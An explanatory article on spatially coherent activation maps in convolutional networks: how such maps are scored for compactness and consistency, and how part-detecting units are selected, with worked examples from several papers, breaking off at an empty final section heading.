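# Spatially coherent activation maps in convolutional networks and what they reveal about units

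## What is an activation map, and when is it spatially coherent?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that people mostly use to recognise what is in an image. It slides many small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high values where the image fits the filter and low values elsewhere. The network learns its filters during training, so people have to find out afterwards what each one responds to. Looking at a filter's activation maps is one of the simplest ways to try. If the maps have high values on the bird's head in many photographs of birds, people may interpret the filter as a head detector.

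Orderly maps like these are called spatially coherent. Researchers have developed ways to identify the filters that produce them, and ways to train networks so that more filters do. It is less clear whether a coherent map justifies calling its filter a "head detector", and the answer depends partly on how the network produces the map.

### From filter to map

A filter is a small block of weights, the numbers that the network adjusts in training. A typical filter in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 75 weights, plus a constant called the bias. In convolution, the network places the filter on a corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and records the sum of the products and the bias. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats the calculation. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs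 / ConvNets)*, from CS231n, define the activation map as the two-dimensional grid of these sums, which gives the response of one filter at every position.

For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 gives the responses 0, 9, 9 on a row of pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 0, 0. The response is zero where the brightness is constant and strong where bright changes to dark. On the mirrored row, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, the responses are −9, −9, 0. Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After that step, the filter responds only where brightness drops from left to right.

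A filter uses the same weights at every position, because a feature worth computing at one place is probably worth computing at another. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each applied at 55 by 55 positions. Sharing weights means the layer needs 34,944 parameters instead of the about 106 million it would need with separate weights for every position. Sharing also makes maps readable, because two equally high values in one map mean that two patches of the input scored equally well on the same weights.

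Deeper layers repeat the procedure on the maps from the layer below, and each filter spans all of those maps. Many networks insert pooling between convolutional layers to save memory and computation. The most common form keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of every map and discards three quarters of the values. VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014 used in much of the research on maps, takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first four pooling steps reduce the grid to 112, 56, 28 and then 14 positions a side. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so it produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 for each photograph. A fifth pooling step reduces each map to 7 by 7.

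A unit is one filter together with its output channel. Some papers call roughly the same thing a "neuron", "channel" or "feature map", and others use "unit" for a single position in a map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. In that cube, a unit is the whole slice for one channel, and an activation is a single cell. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that a network evaluates the same neuron hundreds of times on a single image, once for each overlapping patch. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly as any function of the input that yields one number, including weighted combinations of channels.

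*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced software that plots all the maps of a layer live while someone moves in front of a webcam. The network was a near copy of AlexNet, whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 maps of 13 by 13. Unit 151 of that layer responded to human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces, despite changes in size, pose and lighting. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with no class for faces.

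### Laying the map over the photograph

A grid of 14 by 14 numbers is hard to relate to a picture, so people enlarge it to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a transparent layer of colour. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which gives every pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced a method for matching units to labelled concepts, places each grid value at the centre of the image region it depends on, then interpolates between these points. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses bilinear interpolation to enlarge maps from 64 by 64 to 128 by 128, sets every value below the median to zero, and gives the strongest colour to the 99.9th percentile.

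Some of the tidiness in such a picture comes from how it is drawn. If a 14-by-14 map with a single nonzero value is enlarged to cover a 224-pixel photograph, that value becomes a soft patch about 32 pixels across, with a smooth fade that the network never computed. Setting the weaker half of the values to zero removes faint background activity that a sceptical reader may want to see. It therefore helps to look at the raw grid as well when judging a map by eye.

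The overlay can also mislead about size. The coloured patch marks where a position sits, and the region that can affect that position is usually much larger. That region is the receptive field. One layer of 3-by-3 filters looks at 3 by 3 pixels; a second layer on top of it draws on 5 by 5, a third on 7 by 7, and pooling makes the growth faster. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field for a network with a single path from input to output:

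$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and the product multiplies the strides of all the layers below it. For the last 14-by-14 maps of VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, although neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. The fifth pooling step increases the width to 212 pixels, the figure Araujo and colleagues list for the network. They list 483 for ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, so a position near the middle of its final map can depend on the entire image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more influence because they reach the output by more paths, so the effective receptive field, the part with much influence, is smaller. Still, the receptive field of a bright patch on a bird's head may well include the whole bird.

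A unit's activation map, drawn as a heat map over a photograph, looks like a class activation map, but a class activation map combines hundreds of units. It adds up all the maps in a layer, weighting each by how much its unit counts towards one output, such as "sparrow", and so marks the regions that favoured that output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that after adding up over channels, nobody can tell which detector contributed most at a given position. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly distinguishes methods that show which parts of an image influence a network's decision from its own attempt to find out what single units do.

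### Three properties under one name

"Coherent" can refer to how a map looks in one image, where a unit fires across images, or how the map changes when the image moves. A unit can be coherent in one of these senses but not the others.

Within a single image, a map is compact if its activation gathers in one small region, and smooth if neighbouring positions have similar values. A map can be smooth without being compact. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, use coherence to mean smoothness. They gave each layer of a network a fixed rule, modelled on the cellular automaton Game of Life, that adjusts every value according to its neighbourhood in the layer's input. They compared ten such rules on handwritten digits, in a fully connected network whose layers they had arranged as 28-by-28 grids. Under the rule they chose, the shape of the digit survived through all ten layers. Under another,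 the digit swelled into a saturated region that filled most of the grid and gave no clue to where anything was. The two rules had almost the same smoothness score, 0.94 and 0.95, and Cohen and Gilmore could tell them apart only by looking at the maps.

A unit is consistent if its activation falls on the same object part across many images. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) likewise calls for each filter to represent the same object part across different images. A single image cannot establish consistency, however neat its activation map. The comparison must also use positions relative to the object rather than the image frame, because a bird, for example, can appear anywhere in the picture.

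Equivariance concerns one image before and after a change. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, describe it as the study of how a representation encodes transformations of the input. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) gives the condition for a layer $f$ and an image $X$:

$$f(T(X)) = T'(f(X))$$

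A layer is equivariant to a transformation $T$ if transforming the image by $T$ and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer first and then transforming its output by a matching $T'$. If $T$ moves the photograph 16 pixels to the right, $T'$ moves a 14-by-14 map of VGG-16 one position to the right, apart from effects at the border. If $T'$ changes nothing, the layer is invariant to $T$, which is a special case of equivariance. A layer can be equivariant to one kind of change and not to another. Convolution slides a filter across the image without rotating it, so a unit that responds to a bird's head wherever it appears in the frame may stop responding when the photograph is turned upside down.

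Suppose a network processes a photograph of a sparrow on a lawn. One of its units responds only to the head, another to the head and feet, and a third to every patch of feathers. The head unit's map has a single small patch in this photograph and in others, so it is both compact and consistent. The head-and-feet unit's map has two patches, so it is not compact, but it is consistent because the unit responds to the same two parts every time. The feather unit's map covers the whole body, and it might score best of the three on smoothness because plumage is one large connected area. This unit always responds to the same material but doesn't isolate a part. Shifting the photograph sideways shifts all three maps with it, so a test of equivariance to shifts would not distinguish these units.

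The choice of photographs also matters. If grass hides the sparrow's feet, the head-and-feet unit produces the same map as the head unit. If the sparrow is only thirty pixels long, it covers about two positions of a 14-by-14 grid, and all three units produce nearly the same dot.

### From a tidy map to a part

People often take a coherent map as evidence that the unit detects the part the map highlights. This inference matters to an auditor checking, for example, that a bird classifier relies on beaks and plumage rather than the branch behind them, because the check depends on the units being named correctly. Naming units by hand is slow (*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions hours of work just for the channels that slightly affect one output), so a coherent map would be very useful if it could replace a careful investigation.

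In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) explicitly infer that a filter represents an object part from the fact that it fires in a single region. They observe that in an ordinary network, a filter in a high layer may fire on both the head and the leg of a cat. They therefore train each filter to fire in a single region, on objects of a single category, and say that people can then identify without ambiguity which object parts the network has memorised for classification. Their inference depends on the assumption that a filter that fires repeatedly over various regions is more likely to describe a low-level texture, such as a colour or an edge, than a part. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, also reports this as an assumption.

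The feather unit fits that assumption well. A unit that perfectly detected a sparrow's feet would not, because it would produce two patches, one for each foot, and look like a texture unit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the left and right eyes may each get their own filter, since their surroundings are symmetric but not identical. That may be so, but a unit that detects eyes in general still counts as a failure, even though eyes are a reasonable thing to detect.

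Even a single patch in the right place doesn't establish what a unit detects, because the map shows only where the unit responds and the viewer has to infer what it is responding to. If the patch lands on the sparrow's head every time, the unit could be detecting heads, beaks, or any small dark disc on a paler background. The unit may also respond to something unrelated that the chosen photographs don't contain, in which case it is polysemantic. Yosinski and colleagues found such a unit in the same layer as their face unit. Unit 2 responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of the nine training images that activated it most contained flowers, but it also fired on the flowers of a patterned blanket seen through the webcam.

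## How is spatial coherence measured?

A single layer can produce hundreds of maps for every photograph, too many to judge by eye, so researchers score them with formulas. Some formulas measure compactness or smoothness from the map alone. Consistency is harder to measure because someone first has to mark where the parts of each object are.

### Scores that need only the map

One way to measure compactness is to find the centre of the activation and calculate how far from it the activation lies on average. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, use this distance as a penalty during training and call it the spatial loss:

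$$L_s(\psi) = \frac{\sum_j \psi_j \,\lVert j - c(\psi)\rVert}{\sum_j \psi_j}, \qquad c(\psi) = \frac{\sum_j j\,\psi_j}{\sum_j \psi_j}$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the activation at position $j$, and $c$ is the average position, weighted by activation. The result, or "spread", is a distance in grid cells. A low spread means a compact map.

Suppose a map has a 4 in one cell, a 1 in each of its four neighbours, and zeros everywhere else. The centre is the middle cell, which holds half of the total activation. The other half lies one cell away, so the spread is 0.5. A second map has two 4s, six cells apart, and zeros everywhere else. Its centre is midway between them, where the unit doesn't respond, and the spread is 3.

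The penalty is meant to make each unit active in a single connected area, but a connected area can have a large spread. A straight bar of 13 equal cells, which a unit might produce for a snake, has a spread of 3.2, slightly more than the two separate peaks. Varshneya and colleagues also calculate the spread after a sigmoid function has turned every value in the map into a number between 0 and 1. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the background also adds to the spread. If one cell near the middle of a 14-by-14 map has the value 1 and the other 195 have 0.05, the background holds almost ten times as much activation as the peak, and the spread is about 4.9 instead of 0.

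*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* measures compactness as the share of activation that lies near the strongest position, and calls it purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} \max(0, x_{ij})\;\mathbf{1}(T_{ij} > 0)}{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} \max(0, x_{ij})}$$

The sums run over all units $f$ and all positions, and $T$ is a template centred on the strongest position of each map. With the paper's approximate settings, the template for a 14-by-14 map is positive up to three steps from its centre, counted along rows and columns, which makes a diamond of 25 cells out of 196. The first example map has a purity of 1 and the second 0.5. A completely even map would score about 0.13, so the baseline for comparison is 0.13 rather than zero. Because the formula adds up all the units before dividing, the most active units have the most influence on a layer's score. The paper also uses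 this template in its training loss, so a high purity partly shows that the training objective was met.

Cohen and Gilmore measure smoothness. They treat a map as a sum of waves and calculate how much of its power lies in the long ones. After subtracting the map's mean, they take its two-dimensional Fourier transform and square the size of each component to get the power $P$. The low-frequency power ratio is then

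$$\text{LFPR}(X;\rho) = \frac{\sum_{r(i,j)\le\rho} P_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}}$$

where $r$ is the frequency as a fraction of the highest one on the grid, and the cutoff $\rho$ is 0.25. On their 28-by-28 grids, this keeps waves longer than about six cells. Random noise has the same expected power at every frequency, and 68 of the 783 frequencies fall under the cutoff, so noise scores about 0.09. The fully connected network without their rule also scored 0.09, which means its maps were no smoother than noise by this measure.

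A map with a single active cell also scores 0.09, because a point contains every frequency equally. The first example map scores only 0.24 on the same grid, while a broad hump several cells wide scores almost 1. The ratio is therefore higher for large soft shapes than for small sharp ones, which is why the flooded digit maps described earlier scored so well. Someone looking for part detectors would want a measure that does nearly the opposite.

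These scores also treat each map separately, so they don't measure whether a unit responds to the same part of the bird in every photograph. Suppose a unit's map always has the first shape, a 4 surrounded by 1s, but falls on the bird's head in half of the photographs and on its foot in the rest. The spread is 0.5 every time. Detecting the inconsistency requires knowing where the head is in each photograph.

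### Scores that need annotated parts

Several datasets supply that information. CUB-200-2011, a collection of about 11,800 bird photographs, gives the positions of 15 parts such as the back, breast and tail. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, use such positions, or landmarks, to define location instability. They reason that if a detector always responds to the same part, its distance from any landmark should hardly change from one photograph to the next. For landmark $k$ in image $I$, they calculate

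$$d_I = \frac{\lVert p_k - \hat{p}\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}}, \qquad D_k = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I(d_I)}$$

where $p_k$ is the landmark, $\hat{p}$ is the image position of the strongest response, and the denominator is the diagonal of the image. $D_k$ is the standard deviation of the distance across images. They average it over the head, back and tail, using the 20 images with the highest scores for each detector. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* uses the top 100 images, and chooses other landmarks for other datasets, such as the head and front legs.

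If a unit's distances from the head in four images are 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.014. The unit that alternates between head and foot might have distances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The score depends only on this variation, so a unit that always fires far from the head can have a perfect score, which is appropriate if it detects tails.

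The measure uses only the centre of the strongest response, so nobody has to estimate the size of the image region the unit responds to. It also works for parts without a name, such as half of a head. But it covers only the images that excite the unit most, so a unit that responds strongly to heads and weakly to many other things can still score well.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that such measures suit only ball-shaped parts on objects with a stable structure. Their own network is meant to have units for irregular shapes and for regions such as sky, so they measure which labelled areas a unit's active pixels fall on. For birds, the areas are the head, torso, legs, tail and background. If $P_j$ is the share of active pixels in area $j$, added up over all test images, the unit's inconsistency is the entropy

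$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

The entropy of the active pixels' distribution over areas is zero if they all fall in one area, and 1.61 (using natural logarithms) if they are spread evenly over five. Background counts as an area, so a unit whose active pixels always fall in the sky gets a perfect score of zero.

A layer could achieve low inconsistency by having every unit respond to the head. Shen and colleagues therefore also report diversity, the share of the image's pixels that at least 20% of the units cover. Both measures depend on the threshold above which a pixel counts as active. A high threshold leaves small, tidy regions, which lowers both measures. To compare networks fairly, Shen and colleagues vary the threshold and plot the two measures against each other. Under the 20% rule, ten units that each covered a different tenth of the image would have a diversity of zero, even though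 together they covered all of it, because a pixel counts only if at least two of the ten units cover it.

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores for part-prototype networks. These networks compare every position in their last layer with a set of learned vectors, called prototypes, each of which belongs to one class. The comparison gives each prototype a similarity map, which people read much like a unit's activation map. Earlier papers had mostly supported their claims about prototypes with a few pictures, and Huang and colleagues wanted a test that researchers could not pass by hand-picking examples.

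They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around its highest point, and list the annotated parts inside the box. For each prototype $j$, they then calculate how often each part appears in the box across the test images of the prototype's class. If the most frequent part appears in at least 80% of the images, the prototype counts as consistent. The consistency score is the share of the $M$ prototypes that pass:

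$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\max(a^{j}) \ge 0.8\}$$

Here $a^{j}$ is the list of frequencies for prototype $j$. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo scored 0.97 because it matched the head almost every time, while another failed because it variously matched the wing, belly and feet. In ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind, only 15% to 32% of the prototypes passed, depending on the underlying network.

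The stability score repeats the procedure after adding noise to the photographs. If $o^{j}(x)$ lists the parts in the box for image $x$, $\xi$ is the noise, and $I_j$ is the set of test images of the prototype's class, then

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbf{1}\{o^{j}(x) = o^{j}(x+\xi)\}$$

This is the average share of images in which the list stays exactly the same. It measures robustness to noise rather than compactness or consistency, so a prototype that lands on a different part in every photograph can still be perfectly stable if noise never moves it.

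Other researchers have adopted both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses them to compare its method with earlier ones. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, another annotated bird dataset, and adds separate size measures to assess compactness.

The table shows the landmark-based measures for three imaginary units. The head and foot regions are the same size, and location instability uses only the distance to the head.

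| Where the unit fires | Location instability | Inconsistency | Passes the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head in every image | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |
| Head in half of the images, foot in the rest | 0.20 | 0.69 | No |
| Head and foot in every image, head slightly stronger | 0.01 | 0.69 | Yes |

Inconsistency is the same for the last two units because it pools the pixels of all images, so a unit that alternates between two parts gets the same score as one that always responds to both. Location instability and the 80% test use only the strongest position, so they leave out the foot in the last row. If the foot were sometimes the stronger of the two parts, that unit would look unstable, although its maps would have barely changed.

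### How easily can a unit get a good score?

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* acknowledges that location instability assumes distances between parts stay roughly fixed. The head and tail of a snake can't serve as landmarks, because the distance between them changes whenever the snake moves. A bird causes a milder version of this problem when it turns its head or spreads its wings, so even a perfect detector will not score exactly zero. The paper calls the evaluation of units an open problem, much as *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* did in 2018.

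Location instability also ignores direction and uses only distance. A unit could fire anywhere on a circle around a bird's head, with a radius of a tenth of the image diagonal (about 32 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph), landing on the beak in one image and on the sky above the bird in the next. Its instability for the head would be zero, because its distance from the head never changes. Its distances from the other landmarks would vary somewhat. If the back and tail are 0.3 and 0.5 diagonals from the head, each has an instability of about 0.07, and the average over the three landmarks is 0.047. Networks trained for interpretable units score between 0.065 and 0.076 with the same three landmarks, so this unit would be rated more stable than theirs.

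Recording the direction as well as the distance would expose the wandering unit, but it would also make a good tail detector appear to jump from one side of the head to the other, because some birds face left and others right. The 80% test avoids this because it only checks whether a part is inside the box. However, the test is loose, since it accepts any position within 36 pixels of the part, horizontally and vertically.

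A more serious worry is that a unit may score well just by firing at the same grid position every time. Both papers that use location instability crop their photographs to the object's bounding box, which makes the layout similar from image to image. A unit that responds to any large animal may tend to peak near the middle of the crop. If a unit always fires at the exact centre of a square crop, and the landmark is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the location instability is about 0.10. Units in ordinary networks score about 0.14 to 0.15, and units trained to be interpretable score roughly 0.065 to 0.096. On these assumptions, a unit that detects nothing would score better than ordinary units and almost as well as some of the trained ones.

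Real landmarks are not spread evenly over the crop, so the true figure for a fixed position could be higher or lower. It would be easy to measure, but none of these papers uses a fixed position as a baseline. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compare their detectors with ordinary units and two older methods for extracting parts. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* compares its units with those in ordinary networks, ordinary networks with an extra layer, and networks trained without the paper's loss. Without a fixed-position baseline, it is hard to say how much of a low score comes from following a part.

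Researchers who train networks to discover landmarks usually score a method by fitting a linear formula that predicts the annotated landmarks from the discovered ones. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (2021) tried using only the midpoint of the image, which gave an error of 23.5% across all the bird photographs. It also found that the exact position of the throat alone was enough to beat the best earlier method. A good score therefore doesn't show that a method has found several parts.

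*Object landmark discovery through unsupervised adaptation* (2019) measures the error both in predicting annotated landmarks from a detector's output and in predicting the output from the landmarks. If a detector always chooses the same points, its output is easy to predict because it never changes, but it can't be used to locate the landmarks. A high error in the first direction and a low error in the second therefore reveal a detector whose output does not depend on the image.

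Differences in cropping also make scores from different papers hard to compare. *Unsupervised Monocular 3D Keypoint Discovery from Multi-View Diffusion Priors* (2025) reports that normalised landmark distances depend heavily on how tightly the photographs are cropped, and it compares against earlier methods retrained under identical conditions instead of using their published scores. Location instability has the same weakness because it divides by the image diagonal. If a looser crop makes the bird half as large in the frame, the instability of an unchanged detector also halves.

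The stability score doesn't detect a prototype that responds at the same position in every image, because noise doesn't move its response. Even a prototype that always lands on empty background scores well, because its list of parts is empty both before and after the noise is added. A fixed-position prototype can also score well on consistency if the crops are tight enough to put the same part in the same box in 80% of the images.

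Shen and colleagues compute a baseline by shuffling an ordinary network's maps among different images, so that each map is paired with the wrong photograph, and calculating the inconsistency again. This could show whether a unit follows a part or always fires at the same position. Shuffling should make the score much worse in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. The ordinary networks they tested scored close to this shuffled baseline. The same check would work for location instability and for the 80% test, and it needs no new annotations.

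## Can coherent units be selected from a network that is already trained?

Ordinary training does not optimize for coherent maps, but some units may produce them. Selection methods search a trained network for these units without changing its weights. They take less computation than training filters to be coherent, and an auditor can use them on a network that someone else built. The consistency scores described above could guide the search, but most need annotated parts. Two early methods instead check whether the locations indicated by different units are consistent with one another.

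### Keeping the units that fit a common layout

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, try to distinguish 200 bird species, which often differ only in small details. They treat every unit in a late layer as a possible part detector and keep the units whose responses form the same arrangement, or constellation, across photographs. If one unit always peaks a little above and to the left of another, both are probably responding to parts of the same bird. A unit that responds to leaves will peak in a different place relative to the bird each time.

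Each unit yields one proposed part location per photograph. The activation maps in this layer are too coarse to locate a part precisely, so Simon and Rodner add up a unit's output over all positions and calculate how strongly each pixel affects the total. The pixel with the largest effect becomes the proposed location. If the unit doesn't respond, they treat its part as hidden in that photograph. AlexNet has 256 units in this layer, and VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, has 512.

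The next step fits a model of relative positions. Every photograph $i$ has an unknown reference point $a_i$ on the bird, and every unit $p$ has a preferred offset $d_{v,p}$ from that point. The offset depends on the view $v$, because the head is to the left of the tail in some photographs and to the right in others. The method minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\sum_{p} s_{i,v}\,b_{v,p}\,h_{i,p}\,\lVert \mu_{i,p} - a_i - d_{v,p}\rVert^2$$

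where $\mu_{i,p}$ is the proposed location. The other three symbols are switches with the value 0 or 1: $s$ is 1 if the photograph shows view $v$, $b$ is 1 if the model keeps unit $p$ for that view, and $h$ is 1 if the unit responds in that photograph.

The algorithm estimates the reference points, offsets and views itself. It starts with every reference point at the centre of the image and a random choice of views and units, then improves one set of values at a time. It sets each offset to the unit's average displacement from the reference points, and moves each reference point to the average position that the selected units imply. For each of five views, it keeps the ten units with the lowest squared error. It repeats these steps until the selection stops changing. Simon and Rodner fit a separate model for each species, then keep the ten units that the models use in the most photographs.

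To classify a photograph, the method crops squares around the selected locations, computes features for each crop, and passes these to a linear classifier along with features of the whole image. The table shows the accuracy in percent with no parts, with randomly chosen units, and with selected units.

| Photographs | Network | No parts | Random units | Selected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | AlexNet | 52.2 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
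| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | VGG19 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Dogs | AlexNet | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Cats and dogs | VGG19 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Flowers | VGG19 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| 256 kinds of object | AlexNet | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Selection helps, but much of the gain comes from adding crops. On bird images with VGG19, crops placed using random units raise accuracy by 7.5 points, and choosing the units by constellation adds another 1.6. With AlexNet, each step adds about 8 points. These results show that the selected locations help tell species apart, but not that each unit follows one part. Simon and Rodner list the assumption that one unit corresponds to one part as a limitation.

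Units can also meet the criterion without responding to the bird. If the selected units always peak at the same positions in the frame, the algorithm can put every reference point in the same spot and fit the units with zero error. Some real units may come close to this. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a paper on a tool for comparing units across classes, shows units in a late layer of Inception V3 whose activation concentrates on the border of the image.

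### Splitting a unit into several parts

A unit that responds to the head in some photographs and the neck in others fits no constellation well, so Simon and Rodner's method tends to discard it. Zhang and colleagues keep such a unit in their explanatory graph and try to separate its responses. They fine-tune a network on cropped photographs of one kind of animal, freeze its weights, and then divide each unit's peaks among 20 or 40 "part patterns", depending on the layer. This gives 61,440 patterns for the four layers of VGG-16 that they analyse.

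The algorithm tells two patterns of the same unit apart by their positions relative to patterns in the layer above. Let $\mu_V$ be the typical position of a pattern $V$, and $\mu_{V'}$ that of a related pattern $V'$ in the higher layer. If the algorithm finds $V'$ at position $p_{V'}$ in a photograph, it expects $V$ at

$$p_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'})$$

If a horse's face is 30 pixels further left than usual, the algorithm looks for the ear 30 pixels further left too. It combines the predictions from 15 related patterns into a bell-shaped zone around the expected position. It then treats the unit's map as a mixture of such zones, plus a component for activation that no pattern explains, and adjusts the patterns' typical positions until the mixture fits the training photographs. To locate a pattern in a photograph, it picks the position that best combines strong activation with closeness to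 the expected position.

The patterns from VGG-16 had a location instability of 0.064, compared with 0.140 for ordinary units. For two ResNets, the figures were about 0.085 and 0.13. However, part of this improvement comes from the design. The top layer has no layer above it, so the algorithm searches for each of its patterns around a fixed position in the image, then locates the lower patterns relative to those. In tightly cropped photographs, this alone can lower the instability, just as a unit that always fires at the same position can have low instability. The comparison also used the 500 highest-scoring patterns out of tens of thousands, while the 500 most active units came from a much smaller pool.

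Zhang and colleagues' other test, finding a named part, is more demanding. They use three annotated heads per category to pick out the patterns that go with the head, then use them to find heads in other photographs. Across 30 kinds of animals, the average error was 0.125, about a third lower than the 0.184 of the best competing method. The patterns evidently carry information about where the head is. But according to *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, the method retrieves hundreds of patterns for a single part, so its success doesn't validate any one of them.

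### Finding the object without interpreting its units

Peng, He and Zhao (2017), in *Object-Part Attention Model for Fine-grained Image Classification*, criticize methods like Simon and Rodner's for selecting parts without first locating the whole object, a step that would remove background noise. The object can be located without knowing what any unit detects.

In *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016) found that unit 464 of VGG-16 responded to the tail of a pine warbler and the head of a black-capped vireo. They concluded that a single unit holds "at best weak semantic information", but reasoned that a region where many units respond is probably an object. Their method therefore adds up all 512 maps and keeps the largest connected region where the sum is above its average.

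A box around this region had an intersection over union (IoU) above 50% with the true box for 76.8% of birds, 78.9% of dogs, 91.0% of cars and 94.9% of aircraft, although nobody had trained the network to locate objects. Without the largest-region rule, the figures fall to 45.2% for birds and 59.8% for aircraft, because patches of background stretch the box. The final map is compact partly because this rule deletes smaller, separate regions.

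None of this is evidence about individual units. Swapping the values of different units at any position would leave the sum, and therefore the box, unchanged. The result also depends little on what the network has learned. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, applied the summing and thresholding to a ResNet-50 with random weights. The random network located 41.8% of birds correctly, compared with 44.8% for the trained network and 19.1% for a box around the whole image. They suggest that backgrounds, which have less texture than objects, produce more zeros after the ReLU steps.

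The largest-region rule is still in use. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) multiplies a classifier's map by a map from a second, frozen network and draws a box around the largest region that remains. It applies the same rule and threshold to every method it compares, so any differences between methods must come from their maps.

### How many parts have a detector?

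Researchers have to test single units directly against annotated parts to find out how often the units detect parts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari did this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) for 105 parts of 16 kinds of objects, such as a cow's muzzle or a bicycle's wheel. Their main network was an AlexNet that had also learned to detect whole objects.

They count every local maximum in a unit's map as a detection, however weak, and use the activation as its score. Each detection starts as a box the size of the receptive field, which in the last convolutional layer covers most of the object. A regressor, a simple formula fitted separately for each pair of unit and part, then moves and resizes the box based on the position of the peak and the activations around it. A detection is correct if the final box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with a real instance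 of the part. The unit's overall score is the average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the unit finds most instances with few false alarms.

In the last convolutional layer, the best single unit for each part scored 19.0 on average, compared with 6.1 without the regressor. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then searched for the best combination of units for each part, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate sets. The combinations averaged about 19 units and raised the score to 24.2, because different units covered different appearances of a part. Pooling the individually best units didn't help, since they often covered the same appearance. Using all 256 units lowered the score to 9.2.

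By their criterion, a score above 30, the network had a detector for 34 of the 105 parts. This count includes detectors that combine several units, and fewer parts would pass with a single unit. For a cow's head, for example, the best single unit scored 24.6, while a set of 34 units scored 41.7. A person's head was an exception, since one unit scored 58.2 and adding others did not improve the score. For 71 parts, at least half of the instances could be detected, but often with many false alarms. Most small parts, such as feet, had no detector.

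The count of 34 detectors may be too high. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues deliberately made the test easy by cropping each photograph to the object and using the images on which the network had trained. The regressor can also raise a unit's score. With its help, a single unit in the first layer, which can only respond to something like an edge or a colour, scored 73.0 for the body of a bottle and 48.7 for a horse's torso. These parts fill much of the crop, so a regressor can learn roughly where they are from almost any peak. Some of the 34 detectors may have succeeded because of the typical layout of the crop.

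In a second experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed people the ten images per object class that most activated each unit. People named a concept if the highlighted areas matched it in at least seven images. On average, they judged that 7% of the units responded to a part of the given object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured each unit's effect on the network's score for that object by ablation, setting the unit's map to zero. About nine units per class had a large effect, and people judged that 40% of these responded to a part of the object. Searching for units that matter to the output may therefore find part detectors more efficiently than searching the whole layer. *ChannelExplorer* similarly ranked the units of Inception V3 by how differently they responded to different classes. Removing the bottom 74% did not lower the network's score on ImageNet.

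### Selection in newer networks

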